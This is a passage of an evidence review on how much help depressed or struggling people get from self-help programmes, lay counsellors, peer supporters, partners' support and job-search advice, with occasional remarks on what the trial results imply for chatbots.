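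The benefit of adding a human helper to a self-help programme depends on how depressed a person is. *The Contribution of “Individual Participant Data” Meta-Analyses of Psychotherapies for Depression* describes a 2021 network meta-analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, which used data on individual participants to predict how a particular person would fare with a guided programme, an unguided one or neither. The severity of a person's depression at the start mattered most to how guided and unguided programmes compared, and the two did not differ significantly for people with mild depression. This fits with the 2017 finding that unguided programmes help people about equally whatever their severity, because severely depressed people can benefit from working alone and still have more to gain from a helper. Many people who ask a chatbot about a low mood have mild symptoms or none that a doctor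 would diagnose, so they may lose little by having no human helper.

For some other problems, guidance may matter more. *CBT treatment delivery formats for panic disorder* pooled 55 trials and found that guided self-help did better than usual care, while unguided self-help did not. *Effectiveness and acceptability of cognitive–behavioural therapy delivery formats for obsessive–compulsive disorder* ranked unguided self-help below every other therapy format and found that more people dropped out of it than out of guided self-help.

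The results of Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues suggest that the helper has to do more than make encouraging calls. The effect was 0.62 in trials with weekly encouragement from a person and 0.47 in trials with no support, a difference that could be due to chance. Encouragement did not significantly reduce dropout either.

Contact before the programme starts might be more useful. The same researchers found an effect of 0.59 when a person had screened the participants, by phone or face to face, and 0.41 when nobody had. They suggest that people try harder when they feel accountable to someone. But Cuijpers, Donker and colleagues had found the opposite in their seven trials, with an effect of 0.16 with personal contact at the start and 0.38 without it. Both comparisons are between trials that may also have differed in other ways. An experiment that randomly assigned people to have a first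 conversation or not would be more convincing.

### The World Health Organization's programmes

People who aren't therapists can help deliver self-help programmes. The World Health Organization developed a programme called Self-Help Plus for places with few mental health workers. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* describes it as a course of five two-hour workshops for groups of about 30 people. A recording does most of the teaching, and facilitators lead the activities and discussion. Participants also get an illustrated book, *Doing What Matters in Times of Stress*.

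The programme teaches people to cope with problems they can't solve. They practise bringing their attention back to the present and "unhooking" from distressing thoughts, which means noticing a thought without letting it take over. They also practise making room for painful feelings, being kind to themselves and others, and acting on their values even when life is hard. In *Feeling Good*, by contrast, the reader argues with a distressing thought.

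Researchers have tested Self-Help Plus in Uganda, Turkey, China and several European countries. It reduced distress among Sudanese refugee women in a Ugandan camp and helped to prevent mental disorders among refugees in Turkey and western Europe, according to *Efficacy of a World Health Organization–Guided Self-Help Intervention for Reducing Psychological Distress* (Nickerson, Kurt and colleagues, 2026). The results for health workers are less clear, according to *World Health Organization Evidence-Based Self-Help Plus Intervention for Stress Management via Chatbot*, which sets out a plan to deliver the programme this way.

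Nickerson and colleagues tested the book without the workshops. They recruited 303 distressed refugees around Jakarta, nearly all from Afghanistan. On average, they had been in Indonesia for eight years, with no right to work and little access to services. Two-thirds got the book, audio recordings and a call of 15 to 30 minutes each week for five weeks. The callers were refugees with six days of training and weekly supervision by psychologists. They went over each technique, answered questions and helped people plan when to practise. The control group got only the four assessment interviews that everyone had, and was promised the book afterwards.

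Distress scores averaged 33 out of 50 at the start. After the programme, they averaged 27.6 in the book group and 31.1 in the control group, an effect size of 0.56. A month later, the effect size was 0.45, and 54% of the book group had clearly improved or recovered, compared with 30% of the control group. The effect on how well people managed daily life was smaller, at about 0.2.

The control group improved more than half as much as the group with the book. The researchers think the interviews may have helped, because the interviewers were fellow refugees trained to listen. The people with the book had much more such contact, so part of the 0.56 effect may come from the contact rather than the book's techniques. A trial with five friendly calls and no book could test this.

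Of those assigned to the book, 89% finished all five lessons, far more than in REEACT. The weekly calls, which were much longer than REEACT's, are an obvious reason. But the participants also had few other sources of help and had volunteered through social media and flyers, whereas the British patients already had a doctor. The Indonesian result may therefore be weak evidence of how many people in a rich country would finish the book.

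### Books that nobody has tested

Trials have tested only a tiny share of the self-help books that shops sell. In 2008, Morgan and Jorm could name only two depression books that were on sale and had been tested in trials, *Feeling Good* and *Control Your Depression*. They named three more, including *Mind Over Mood*, that took a similar approach and might help but had not been tested. They found no trials of bibliotherapy in people who had not been selected for depression, a group that includes most people who buy self-help books.

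The psychologist Gerald Rosen has argued since the 1970s that evidence for one self-help book does not carry over to an untested book that teaches the same techniques, because a technique that works in a therapist's office may fail when people have to apply it alone. A therapist notices when someone has misunderstood an exercise or stopped doing it. A book can only prevent these problems through its writing, and two books on the same therapy can differ greatly in how clear they are and how much they demand. REEACT supports Rosen's argument and extends it to tested programmes, since both of its programmes had worked in earlier trials but failed with different patients in a different setting.

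Expert ratings are a partial substitute for trials. *Popular Self-Help Books for Anxiety, Depression, and Trauma* (Redding, Herbert and colleagues, 2008) rated bestselling books on how well their content fitted the scientific evidence. Such ratings can help readers avoid bad advice, but they can't show whether people who buy a book get better. Similarly, knowing that a chatbot explains cognitive behavioural therapy correctly doesn't tell us whether its users get better.

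Some of the exercises that popular books recommend have been tested separately in trials. *Rapid Review and Meta-Meta-Analysis of Self-Guided Interventions* (Fischer, Bortolini and colleagues, 2020) summarised 34 meta-analyses of things people can do on their own to feel better. In one of these analyses, gratitude exercises, such as listing things one is thankful for, reduced depression by 0.17. In another, they raised life satisfaction by 0.17 compared with a neutral activity, but by only 0.03 compared with another positive activity, so thinking about something pleasant may do as much good as being grateful. Acts of kindness raised well-being by 0.28. Across many studies, writing about painful experiences had almost no effect on depression on average.

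These effects are mostly smaller than those of full programmes for depression. The exercises are also much shorter, and people who already feel fairly well have less room to improve.

### How large is the benefit?

A reasonable estimate of the effect size for unguided self-help is 0.2 to 0.35 compared with usual care, measured at the end of the programme. The lower end is close to the 0.23 that Cuijpers, Donker and colleagues found in trials with usual care. The upper end is the 0.35 from Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, which is not corrected for publication bias. This range is an average for people with symptoms of depression, and the benefit can be nil where few people use the programme, as in REEACT. Compared with a waiting list, the effect size is about 0.7.

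For guided self-help, the range is about 0.45 to 0.6 standard deviations, but the controls were weaker. This range comes from the 24 trials of guided internet programmes, which had various control groups, and the refugee trial, whose control group had only interviews. The benefit over usual care alone would probably be somewhat smaller. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 5 points, unguided self-help would lower the average score by 1 to 1.75 points more than usual care, and guided self-help by 2.25 to 3 points more than these weaker controls.

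## How much do trained lay counsellors and peer supporters help?

Lay counsellors and peer supporters help mainly through conversation, rather than through a book or programme. Health services can train many more of them than psychologists, and at lower cost. Their results are also relevant to chatbots, because if lay counsellors and peer supporters do as well as professionals, much of what makes a conversation helpful can't depend on years of study.

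### Does professional training matter?

Psychologists have argued about this since 1979, when Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 studies comparing professional therapists with "paraprofessionals", often college students or other helpers without graduate training in therapy. Durlak tallied the results study by study and concluded that the paraprofessionals did at least as well, regardless of the quality of the study.

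Stein and Lambert (1984), in *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*, thought the evidence too weak to support this. They cite Fisher and Nietzel, who rejected nearly all of the 42 studies. In a larger collection of therapy studies they discuss, only about 30% of the therapists had five or more years of training and experience combined. If lay helpers do as well as therapists this inexperienced, we still learn little about how they would compare with experienced ones.

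In 1984, Hattie, Sharpley and Rogers went further than Durlak by combining the results statistically, and concluded that the patients of paraprofessionals improved more than those of professionals. Berman and Norton (1985), in *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?*, replied that this conclusion came from unsuitable studies and faulty statistics. When they left out the problematic studies and reorganised the data, they found the two kinds of helper about equally effective. Professionals seemed slightly better in brief treatments and with older patients.

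One study often measures many things. If a study of 20 patients uses five questionnaires, it produces five effect sizes, all from the same 20 people. A reviewer who counts them as five separate findings gives the study too much influence and makes the overall average look more certain than it is. Stein and Lambert warned that, for this reason, the 46 effect sizes in their review were not independent.

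Later reviewers mostly agreed with Berman and Norton. *Another dodo bird verdict?* (1995) examined the main criticisms of the studies and found no sign that the studies' flaws had systematically biased the results against professionals. *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy* concluded that paraprofessionals' clients usually do better than control groups and about as well as professionals' clients.

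In the best-known single trial, from 1979, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley assigned distressed college students either to experienced therapists or to professors who had no training in therapy but were chosen for their warmth. On average, the two groups improved about equally, although Strupp and Hadley had expected the therapists' technical skills to produce better results. Researchers who later reanalysed the trial argued that the group averages had misled people about what it showed.

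The trial was also very small, with about 15 students in each group. Stein and Lambert calculated from independent clinicians' ratings that the professors' students did 0.19 standard deviations worse than the therapists' students. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 worse to 0.5 better, so the trial could easily have missed a large advantage for the therapists. Because the professors were unusually warm people who met their students repeatedly, we can learn little from their results about help from an average acquaintance.

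Most of the early comparisons were too small to show that two kinds of help were equally good. A trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one. If two kinds of help are equally good, researchers need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a disadvantage of 0.2 standard deviations. Nobody ran a trial of that size in North America until the 2020s.

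### Trials in poorer countries

Most recent research on lay counsellors comes from countries with few mental health professionals, where the alternative is often no help. Connolly, Vanchu-Orosco and colleagues (2021), in *Mental health interventions by lay counsellors*, pooled 20 trials from 19 studies in Africa and Asia, with 5,612 participants. They included only counsellors from the local community with no previous mental health training, and excluded health workers, teachers and peer supporters.

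The average effect size was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.87). By the calculation used earlier, a randomly chosen person who saw a counsellor has a 67% chance of scoring better than a randomly chosen person in the control group.

That average is a poor guide to how much a lay counsellor would help someone with low mood or a difficult job. Thirteen of the 19 studies mainly measured post-traumatic stress, in groups such as refugees, survivors of the Rwandan genocide and children in war zones. Only four focused on depression, alone or combined with anxiety. Eleven compared treatment with a waiting list, which tends to inflate effects. The table shows simple averages of the effect sizes Connolly and colleagues list for each trial.

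| Control group | Trials | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 11 | 0.65 |
| No treatment | 2 | 0.58 |
| Usual care | 2 | 1.48 |
| Enhanced usual care | 5 | 0.31 |

Enhanced usual care is ordinary care that the researchers have improved, for example by training clinic staff to recognise depression. It is the most demanding comparison in the table, and the effect against it is about half the effect against a waiting list. The figure for usual care is high mainly because of one trial among Zambian children, which found an effect of 2.13.

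Three of the waiting-list trials also deserve scepticism. They tested a single session of "thought field therapy", in which people tap on points on their body while thinking about a distressing memory. Volunteers learned it in two days, and the effects were 0.78, 1.35 and 1.82. Two of these are larger than the average of 0.95, described earlier, for full courses of depression therapy in trials with waiting lists. The review's lead author ran two of the three trials, although she took no part in assessing them for the review. Without these three, the average for the waiting-list trials falls from 0.65 to 0.39.

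Training ran from two days to a year, but the trials can't show how much training counsellors need. The effect was about zero in the two studies with a year of training and practice, but those counsellors ran classroom programmes for children affected by war, many of whom may have had few symptoms to reduce. The volunteers with two days of training treated traumatised adults. To find out what training adds, researchers would have to teach the same programme to two groups of counsellors for different lengths of time.

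A trial in Goa, India, suggests that the effect of lay counselling depends on the care patients already have. Twelve counsellors worked in public clinics and 12 in private ones. The counsellors' patients in public clinics did better than the control group, with an effect of 0.33. Those in private clinics did not benefit, perhaps because many already had a doctor who knew them.

Markkula, Lehti and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of non-medical health worker-led counselling on psychological distress*, cite a 2017 review that also found a benefit. Daisy Singla and colleagues reviewed 27 trials of psychological treatments delivered by non-specialists and found an average effect size of 0.49. Treatments tended to work better when they included elements such as building a relationship, dealing with emotions and improving how people get on with others. This fits the idea that warm professors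 could do well without technical skills, but the review compared different trials, so other differences between the programmes could explain the pattern.

*Lay Counselor Delivery of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (TF-CBT)* (Godfrey, George and Lee, 2026) lists four reviews that support treatment by lay counsellors. One is from Cochrane, which is known for strict reviews of medical evidence. The Cochrane review covered a broader group than Connolly and colleagues did, because it included health workers such as nurses who are not mental health specialists.

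Markkula and colleagues ran a trial in rural Nepal. The country has about 50 psychiatrists for 29 million people. They recruited 287 distressed adults at two health posts, most of them socially disadvantaged women. Half could see a counsellor for five sessions of about 45 minutes within a month. The counsellor asked what the person wanted to change, looked for ways of coping that had worked before, and helped them make a plan. The programme also included breathing exercises and relaxation, which are familiar in Nepal. The other half received enhanced usual care from health workers with about eight days of mental health training.

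Six months after the trial began, about 81% of the people offered counselling had at least halved their depression score, compared with about 42% of the control group. The effect size was 0.72. But these counsellors were "lay" only in a loose sense, since they had trained for six months and the job required at least three years of counselling experience.

### The Friendship Bench

The most famous lay counselling programme began in Harare, Zimbabwe, where the psychiatrist Dixon Chibanda trained older women to offer talking therapy on wooden benches outside city clinics. The women, known as "grandmothers", already worked for the clinics as community health workers, and their training in the therapy took little more than a week.

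The grandmothers use problem-solving therapy, which has a fixed order of steps:

1. The patient describes everything that is troubling them, and the grandmother listens and asks questions.
2. The patient chooses one problem to work on first.
3. Together they think of possible solutions.
4. The patient picks one and makes a specific plan to carry it out before the next meeting.
5. At the next meeting they review what happened, then adjust the plan or move on to another problem.

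On the Friendship Bench, a grandmother trained as a lay counsellor guides the patient through the steps of solving a problem but leaves the choice of solution to them. Someone who has lost a job and can't pay the rent might decide to ask a relative about selling vegetables at the market, and agree on a day to do it. Much of the conversation is about money, marriage or illness rather than psychological symptoms, so the Friendship Bench is closer to everyday life guidance than most therapy is.

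In a trial of the programme published in 2016, Chibanda and colleagues randomly assigned 24 clinics, rather than individual patients, so that people in the control group would not see others at the same clinic using the bench. The trial included 573 patients with symptoms of depression or anxiety, about 40% of whom had HIV. At half the clinics, patients could have six sessions with a grandmother and then join a support group with others who had used the bench. At the rest, they received usual care plus information and support for their condition.

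After six months, 14% of patients at the Friendship Bench clinics had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% at the other clinics. That is an unusually large difference for a talking therapy. The trial could not separate the effects of problem-solving, the grandmothers' attention and the support group, because the Friendship Bench clinics offered patients all three. The result may also depend on the setting, because patients in Harare had few other places to go for help and the grandmothers were respected women from the same community.

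### Lay helpers against specialists

The trials in poorer countries mostly compare lay counselling with little or no help, so they can't show what a person loses by seeing a lay counsellor instead of a psychologist. *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports on SUMMIT, a trial in the United States and Canada that tested this directly with 1,230 people who had symptoms of depression and were pregnant or had recently given birth.

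The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to specialists, who were psychologists, psychiatrists or social workers with at least five years of experience in therapy. The other half saw nurses, midwives or doulas (who support women during pregnancy and birth). The nurses, midwives and doulas had experience caring for patients but no formal mental health training before the trial. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to meet their helper in person or by video.

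Everyone got the same treatment, six to eight weekly sessions of behavioural activation. This therapy is based on the idea that depressed people stop doing things they enjoy or value, which makes them feel worse. With the helper, a participant tracks what she does and how it affects her mood, chooses activities that matter to her and schedules them. She also learns to notice when she is avoiding something.

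SUMMIT was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one kind of help is worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 10% of the average score among the specialists' patients, or 0.89 points on a 30-point depression scale. Judging from the published confidence intervals, that is about 0.18 standard deviations.

Three months after joining, participants averaged 9.27 points with the non-specialists and 8.91 with the specialists. The gap of 0.36 points is only about 0.07 standard deviations. The upper limit for the true gap was 0.86, just inside the non-inferiority margin, so the researchers concluded that non-specialists were not inferior.

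The result was close. The published intervals imply that the limit of 0.86 allows a 5% risk of wrongly passing a treatment that is worse by the full margin, while many non-inferiority trials allow only 2.5%. At 2.5%, the limit would be about 0.96, slightly over the margin, but the analysis that adjusted for differences between participants would still pass, with a limit of about 0.85. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because even a gap of 0.96 is smaller than 1.4 points, which the researchers cite as the lowest estimate of a noticeable change on this scale.

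The two groups also differed little in anxiety, quality of life and satisfaction with the treatment. Among participants with severe depression, average scores fell from about 22 to 11.5 with non-specialists and to 11 with specialists. Video sessions were not inferior to meetings in person, and people assigned to video attended more sessions. Kaliush, Molina and colleagues found in *Behavioral Activation for Perinatal Suicide Ideation* that suicidal thoughts became less common during the treatment, with no clear difference between non-specialists and specialists. But the trial excluded people at high risk of suicide, so it doesn't show that non-specialists can treat them safely.

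Before treatment, 61% of participants said they would rather see a specialist and only 2% preferred a non-specialist. Afterwards, average satisfaction was nearly the same, at 3.40 out of 4 with non-specialists and 3.44 with specialists.

SUMMIT had no untreated control group, so it can't show how much either kind of helper achieved. The average score fell from 15.8 to about 9, but some of that would have happened anyway. At three months, participants who attended no sessions averaged 11.0, compared with 9.0 for those who attended at least one. This suggests that much of the fall was not due to the sessions, but it is not a reliable measure of their benefit, because people who never attend may differ from those who do. Singla and colleagues argue that earlier trials had already shown that behavioural activation works.

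The results also apply mainly to university-educated patients, who made up 70% of participants, and to behavioural activation, a therapy simple enough to describe in a short manual. A specialist's extra training may help more when the right treatment is unclear or a patient has several disorders at once.

### Peer support and its different outcomes

A peer supporter who has recovered from depression can describe their own worst months and how they ended, which a lay counsellor usually can't. Peer support programmes include weekly phone calls, support groups and paid jobs in psychiatric services.

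Peer support seems to reduce symptoms of depression. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Pfeiffer and colleagues found an effect size of 0.59 compared with usual care, in seven trials with 869 people. In another seven trials, peer support and group cognitive behavioural therapy did not clearly differ, but those trials had only 301 participants in total, too few to show that the two are equally good.

In one of the larger trials, Dennis and colleagues (2009) tested whether peers could prevent postnatal depression in 701 Canadian women at high risk of it. Half of the women could talk by phone with a mother who had recovered from postnatal depression and attended a short training session. Twelve weeks after giving birth, 14% of the women offered calls had scores that suggested depression, compared with 25% of the others.

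The results are different for people who already use mental health services, many of whom have long-term conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. White and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of one-to-one peer support in these services and found that it slightly improved empowerment and "recovery" but did not clearly improve symptoms. In this research, recovery means having hope, a sense of control and a life that feels worthwhile, even if the illness continues. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lyons and colleagues found that peer support groups slightly improved overall recovery scores, but did not improve symptoms or separate measures of hope and empowerment.

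These findings are compatible. A mother with new, fairly mild depression may get better when someone understands and encourages her. Talking to a peer is less likely to stop the voices of someone who has heard them for 20 years, but it may help that person believe that a good life is possible anyway. People who have spent months hearing a peer talk about recovery may also learn to answer questionnaires about it more positively.

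In an umbrella review of 35 reviews of peer support, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found mixed results overall, with some evidence of benefits for depression, recovery and people's confidence in managing their lives. They rated nearly all of the reviews as low or critically low in quality, so the research is still uncertain. There is less evidence on loneliness, which is surprising because company is one of the most obvious things a peer can offer.

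Online peer support is cheaper still and in some ways closer to using a chatbot, since people type to strangers at any hour, but the evidence for it is weaker. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned Australians with symptoms of depression to an online support group, a self-help programme, both or a control website. The support group had not reduced depression by the end of the three months it ran, but its members were doing better than the control group at six and twelve months. The self-help programme had an early benefit that disappeared by six months. The support group's benefit may have been delayed because people needed time to use what others told them, but a single trial whose results change between follow-ups is weak evidence.

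In a trial with 300 Americans who had serious mental illnesses, Kaplan and colleagues (2011) found that people offered an unmoderated email list or message board did no better than those who waited. Those who took part most reported more distress, though this may be because distressed people posted more. Trials of groups for young people, covered in a later section, give clearer evidence that contact with peers can do harm.

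### What organised lay help has that casual advice lacks

The lay helpers in these trials were more like professionals than the word "lay" implies. A friend who gives advice may be just as kind, but rarely has the same preparation or support.

Programmes start by choosing people who are likely to be good at the job. In Karachi, Pakistan, researchers picked 12 women for their communication skills, motivation, literacy and freedom to move about. In other trials described by Connolly and colleagues, candidates acted out conversations so researchers could judge their social skills. SUMMIT was stricter. After a training workshop, its helpers treated up to two patients under supervision during an eight-week internship, and only those who then met a set standard could join the trial. So its results apply to people who met that standard, not to the average nurse or midwife.

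Helpers also follow a written plan for each session, which stops the conversation from drifting and spares them from having to invent a treatment. The plan usually also limits how much advice they give. The Nepalese counsellors and Zimbabwean grandmothers asked people to choose their own goals and solutions, whereas friends often say what they would do themselves. SUMMIT's non-specialists followed the manual more closely than the specialists did. Singla and colleagues suggest this was because the non-specialists had more structured supervision and no old habits from other kinds of therapy.

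In supervision, an experienced person regularly reviews the helper's work. SUMMIT's non-specialists met their supervisor between once a week and once every two months. They also rated recordings of one another's sessions every month, using a 20-item checklist. In Nepal, counsellors typically discussed difficult cases with a senior colleague one to three times a week. Connolly and colleagues cite research from South Africa in which poor supervision, uneven training and unclear roles led lay counsellors to depart from the treatment they were meant to give.

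It is hard to say how much supervision improves results. Connolly and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, and 15 of them reported some kind of supervision, which leaves few for comparison. Godfrey and colleagues also note that earlier reviews found patchy reporting of training and supervision. An experiment would answer the question by giving some counsellors close supervision and others very little, but it would be hard to justify if patients might suffer.

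Repeated contact probably matters as well. A helper who sees someone every week can ask whether they carried out the plan, and can change it if it failed. Most people also kept attending. In SUMMIT, 80% of participants completed at least four sessions, and in Nepal, 74% of those offered counselling had at least five. The median patient in REEACT, the British trial of computerised therapy, completed only one or two. The people in these trials differed in many ways, but one plausible reason for the higher attendance is that people knew a helper was expecting them.

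Organised programmes can also refer people whose problems are too serious for a lay helper. The Nepalese researchers excluded seven people with psychotic symptoms and arranged treatment for those who needed it. In SUMMIT, anyone who reported thoughts of self-harm answered further questions about their risk of suicide. This screening makes lay counselling safer, but it also means the trials leave out many of the people who are hardest to help. An untrained friend or a chatbot that talks to everyone may therefore face more difficult cases than the counsellors did.

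These safeguards are difficult to maintain outside a trial. The Thinking Healthy Programme, in which community health workers offer cognitive behavioural therapy to depressed mothers, is an example. In its first trial, in rural Pakistan, 77% of the women offered it recovered, compared with 47% in enhanced usual care, and the World Health Organization then adopted it. According to *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers*, which reports a newer trial, the programme was hard to expand in Pakistan because the health workers had too many other duties and the quality of training and supervision was difficult to maintain.

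The newer trial tested a way around this. The researchers trained local women with no healthcare experience, whose qualification was their own experience of motherhood and its difficulties. Each woman took a tablet to her sessions, with an app that taught the therapy through stories with animated characters. This left her free to listen, sympathise and encourage. The app also supported training and supervision, so she did not need a specialist to oversee her day to day.

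The trial covered 70 groups of villages and 980 depressed pregnant women. Half of the village groups had peers with the app, and the rest had health workers delivering the original programme. The peers did better at three months after birth, when 92% of the women with a peer had recovered from depression, compared with 84% of those with a health worker. By six months the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Like SUMMIT, the trial had no untreated group.

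The trial compared two complete packages, so it can't separate the app's effect from the peer's, but it shows that women without clinical training can get good results when software supplies the technique. In the trial, the new version cost $69 per woman, compared with $59 for the original. The researchers estimate that if each peer saw about 40 women a year instead of six, the new version would cost $24 per woman, compared with $44 for the original.

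## Does everyday advice on relationships, work and decisions improve lives?

Most people take a personal problem to friends or family first, but researchers know less about how well this works than about self-help books or lay counsellors. They can't randomly assign people to have friends or relatives who give good advice, so they ask couples and friends about the support they give each other, or run short experiments on how people use a stranger's advice. Practical advice from organisations is easier to test, and researchers have run large trials of advice for job seekers, couples and parents.

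### Support from partners

People who receive a lot of support often feel no better than those who receive little, and some feel worse. One likely reason is that people get more support on bad days. Maisel and Gable (2009) mention others: receiving help may lower people's self-esteem or draw their attention to the problem, and the helper may not be very good at helping.

Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) suspected that noticing the help can itself cause distress. They studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. In daily diaries, examinees recorded the support they received and their partners recorded the support they gave. Partners reported many acts of support that the examinees did not, and examinees coped better with this "invisible" support than with support they noticed. A partner who takes over the cooking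 without mentioning it may help more than one who asks how the revision is going.

This was not an experiment, so there is another possible explanation. An examinee who has had a terrible day may be more likely to notice and remember being comforted, which would make visible support look worse than it is. Bolger and Amarel (2007) addressed this problem in experiments with students who expected to give a speech. Another student, secretly working with the researchers, offered help either openly or indirectly. Indirect help left the students less distressed than open help did. But the help came from a stranger and lasted only a few minutes, so the result may not hold in a marriage.

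In a diary study of 67 couples who lived together, Maisel and Gable found that both visible and invisible support went with less sadness and anxiety only when the support was responsive, meaning that it showed understanding and care. The kind of help may matter too. *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment* (Shrout, Herman and Bolger, 2006) analysed diaries from 68 law graduates and their partners in the month before the exam. Earlier work had found that emotional support had both costs and benefits for the examinees' moods. Practical support seemed to benefit them, at least when the researchers relied on the partners' reports of giving it.

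People who ask a chatbot for help know they are getting it, but they asked for it and don't have to worry about looking weak to someone they live with. The diary studies therefore can't show whether visible help from a machine has the same drawback.

### Friends who make a problem worse

Friends can also keep a problem going by talking about it too much. Rose (2002), in *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, called this co-rumination, which means going over the same problems repeatedly, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. Rose surveyed 608 American pupils, the youngest in third grade and the oldest in ninth, and found that those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

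Unhappy children have more to talk about, so a survey taken once can't show that the talking made them unhappy. Rose and colleagues later followed 813 pupils for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start (talked over problems at length with friends) became more depressed and anxious, while their friendships grew closer. Boys who co-ruminated more also grew closer to their friends, but didn't become more depressed or anxious. This is better evidence than a single survey, but it wasn't an experiment, and the girls who co-ruminated more may have had problems that were already getting worse. If the effect is real, people's satisfaction with a conversation is a bad guide to whether it helped, since the same habit brings friends closer and lowers their mood.

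How friends react to serious news may matter even more. The psychologist Sarah Ullman has spent decades studying what happens when women tell someone that they have been sexually assaulted. Some listeners believe and comfort them, while others blame them, doubt the story, make decisions for them or tell them to move on. In Ullman's surveys, women who received more of these negative reactions had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, while supportive reactions had a weaker and less consistent link with recovery. This suggests that a listener's first task is to avoid harmful reactions.

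The surveys don't prove that the reactions caused the symptoms. Women with severe symptoms may remember a clumsy remark as crueller than it was, or may strain the patience of the people around them. Sexual assault is also far more serious than most problems people take to a friend, so a tactless reply about a difficult boss probably does less harm.

### How people use advice

Researchers can run proper experiments on advice if they choose questions with known answers. In those of Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000), participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimate and could then change their own. The researchers worked out how much weight each participant gave to the advice:

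final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × advice

People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, where 0 means ignoring it and 0.5 means averaging it equally with their own opinion. They do this even when the adviser is as likely to be right as they are. Yaniv attributes this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's reasons.

Giving advice too little weight often reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose two people are equally well informed, their errors are independent, and each is typically wrong by 10 years. Averaging their estimates would reduce the typical error to 10 × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 7.1 years. If one person instead gave the other's estimate a weight of 0.3, the typical error would be 10 × √(0.7² + 0.3²), or 7.6 years, which still achieves most of the possible reduction.

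People who hold on to their own opinions lose more accuracy when the adviser knows more. If the adviser is typically wrong by only 5 years, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 leaves an error of 7.2 years, while the best weight, 0.8, would leave 4.5.

People are also bad at recognising useful advice. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) ran a series of studies in which 8,693 adults played a game after receiving advice from earlier players. The best players' advice was no more useful than anyone else's, but participants believed it had helped them more, even though they did not know how well their advisers had played. The best players had given more advice, and participants apparently mistook quantity for quality.

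The game was a word puzzle, and as The Psychologist points out, people with more time to absorb a long list of tips might have gained more from it. Still, the result is a reason to distrust ratings of advice. A chatbot can produce as many suggestions as anyone wants, and users may rate an answer highly just because it is long.

To find out whether advice about careers and relationships helps, researchers have to give it to some people and not others and compare how their lives go, because they can't look up the right decision.

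### Advice for job seekers

Work is the easiest part of life to study this way, because governments keep records of who has a job and what they earn. *Learning about job search* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2018) tested a brochure for recently unemployed people in Germany, much of which a sensible friend would have told them. The brochure described the state of the job market, explained that finding work gets harder the longer people wait, and suggested ways of searching, such as asking friends and using online platforms. It also told readers that frustration was normal and not to let rejections discourage them.

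The researchers posted the brochure to 13,471 randomly chosen people and compared them with 40,282 others, according to *Providing Job Search Information to Improve Job Seekers' Employment and Earnings* by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The brochure had no measurable effect on employment or earnings overall. In a trial this large, even an average gain of four days' work a year would probably have been detectable.

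People at high risk of long-term unemployment seemed to benefit. Over the following year, those who received the brochure worked about four days more than the 111-day average of similar people who did not. They also earned €446 more, or about 4%. A benefit in only one subgroup may be due to chance, but each brochure cost less than €1, so it would be worth sending even if the true gain were a small fraction of €446.

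Advice tailored to the person may do more. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, invited 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies on the researchers' website once a week for 12 weeks. For the first three weeks everyone used an ordinary search page. Then half of them could switch to a version that gave advice:

1. The job seeker named the occupation they wanted.
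2. The site listed occupations that people from that line of work often move into, and others that need similar skills.
3. With one more click, the site searched for nearby vacancies in all of them.
4. Maps showed where there were fewer unemployed people for each vacancy.

People offered the new version considered a wider range of jobs and got 44% more interviews. Almost all the benefit went to those who had been searching narrowly. Their interviews doubled, and the gain was larger among those out of work for more than 80 days. Belot and colleagues suggest that newly unemployed people still expect to find a job like their last one, and become more open to other ideas after a few months of failure. People who had already searched widely became more selective and did not get more interviews.

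However, the researchers found no sign that more people got jobs. So few people find work in any given week that 300 participants were too few to test this. An interview in an unfamiliar occupation may also be less likely to lead to an offer. In a later trial with long-term unemployed people (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022), the suggestions had positive effects on finding a stable job, but these were statistically significant only among people who had used the search site at least once.

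More intensive help seems to work much better in the research literature than in large trials. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 47 job-search programmes, Songqi Liu and colleagues found that participants' odds of finding work were 2.67 times those of control groups. If 40% would have found work anyway, that would raise the share to 64%. Many of these programmes were small, and some studies didn't assign people at random, so people keener to work may have been more likely to join. Programmes that both taught skills and tried to raise motivation worked best.

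The gains can also be temporary, so short studies can overstate them. Cottier, Flueckiger and colleagues, in *Does Job Search Assistance Really Raise Employment*, followed people in a randomised pilot for three years. Those assigned to job-search help were more likely than the others to be employed in the first year, no more likely in the second and less likely in the third. They found jobs faster but also lost them faster.

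### When one person's gain is another's loss

An ordinary trial relies on the assumption that helping one group doesn't affect the control group. This is false if the two groups are competing for the same jobs, because a candidate with better interview technique may get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone in the control group. The comparison then includes the same job twice, as a gain for the helped group and as a loss for the control group.

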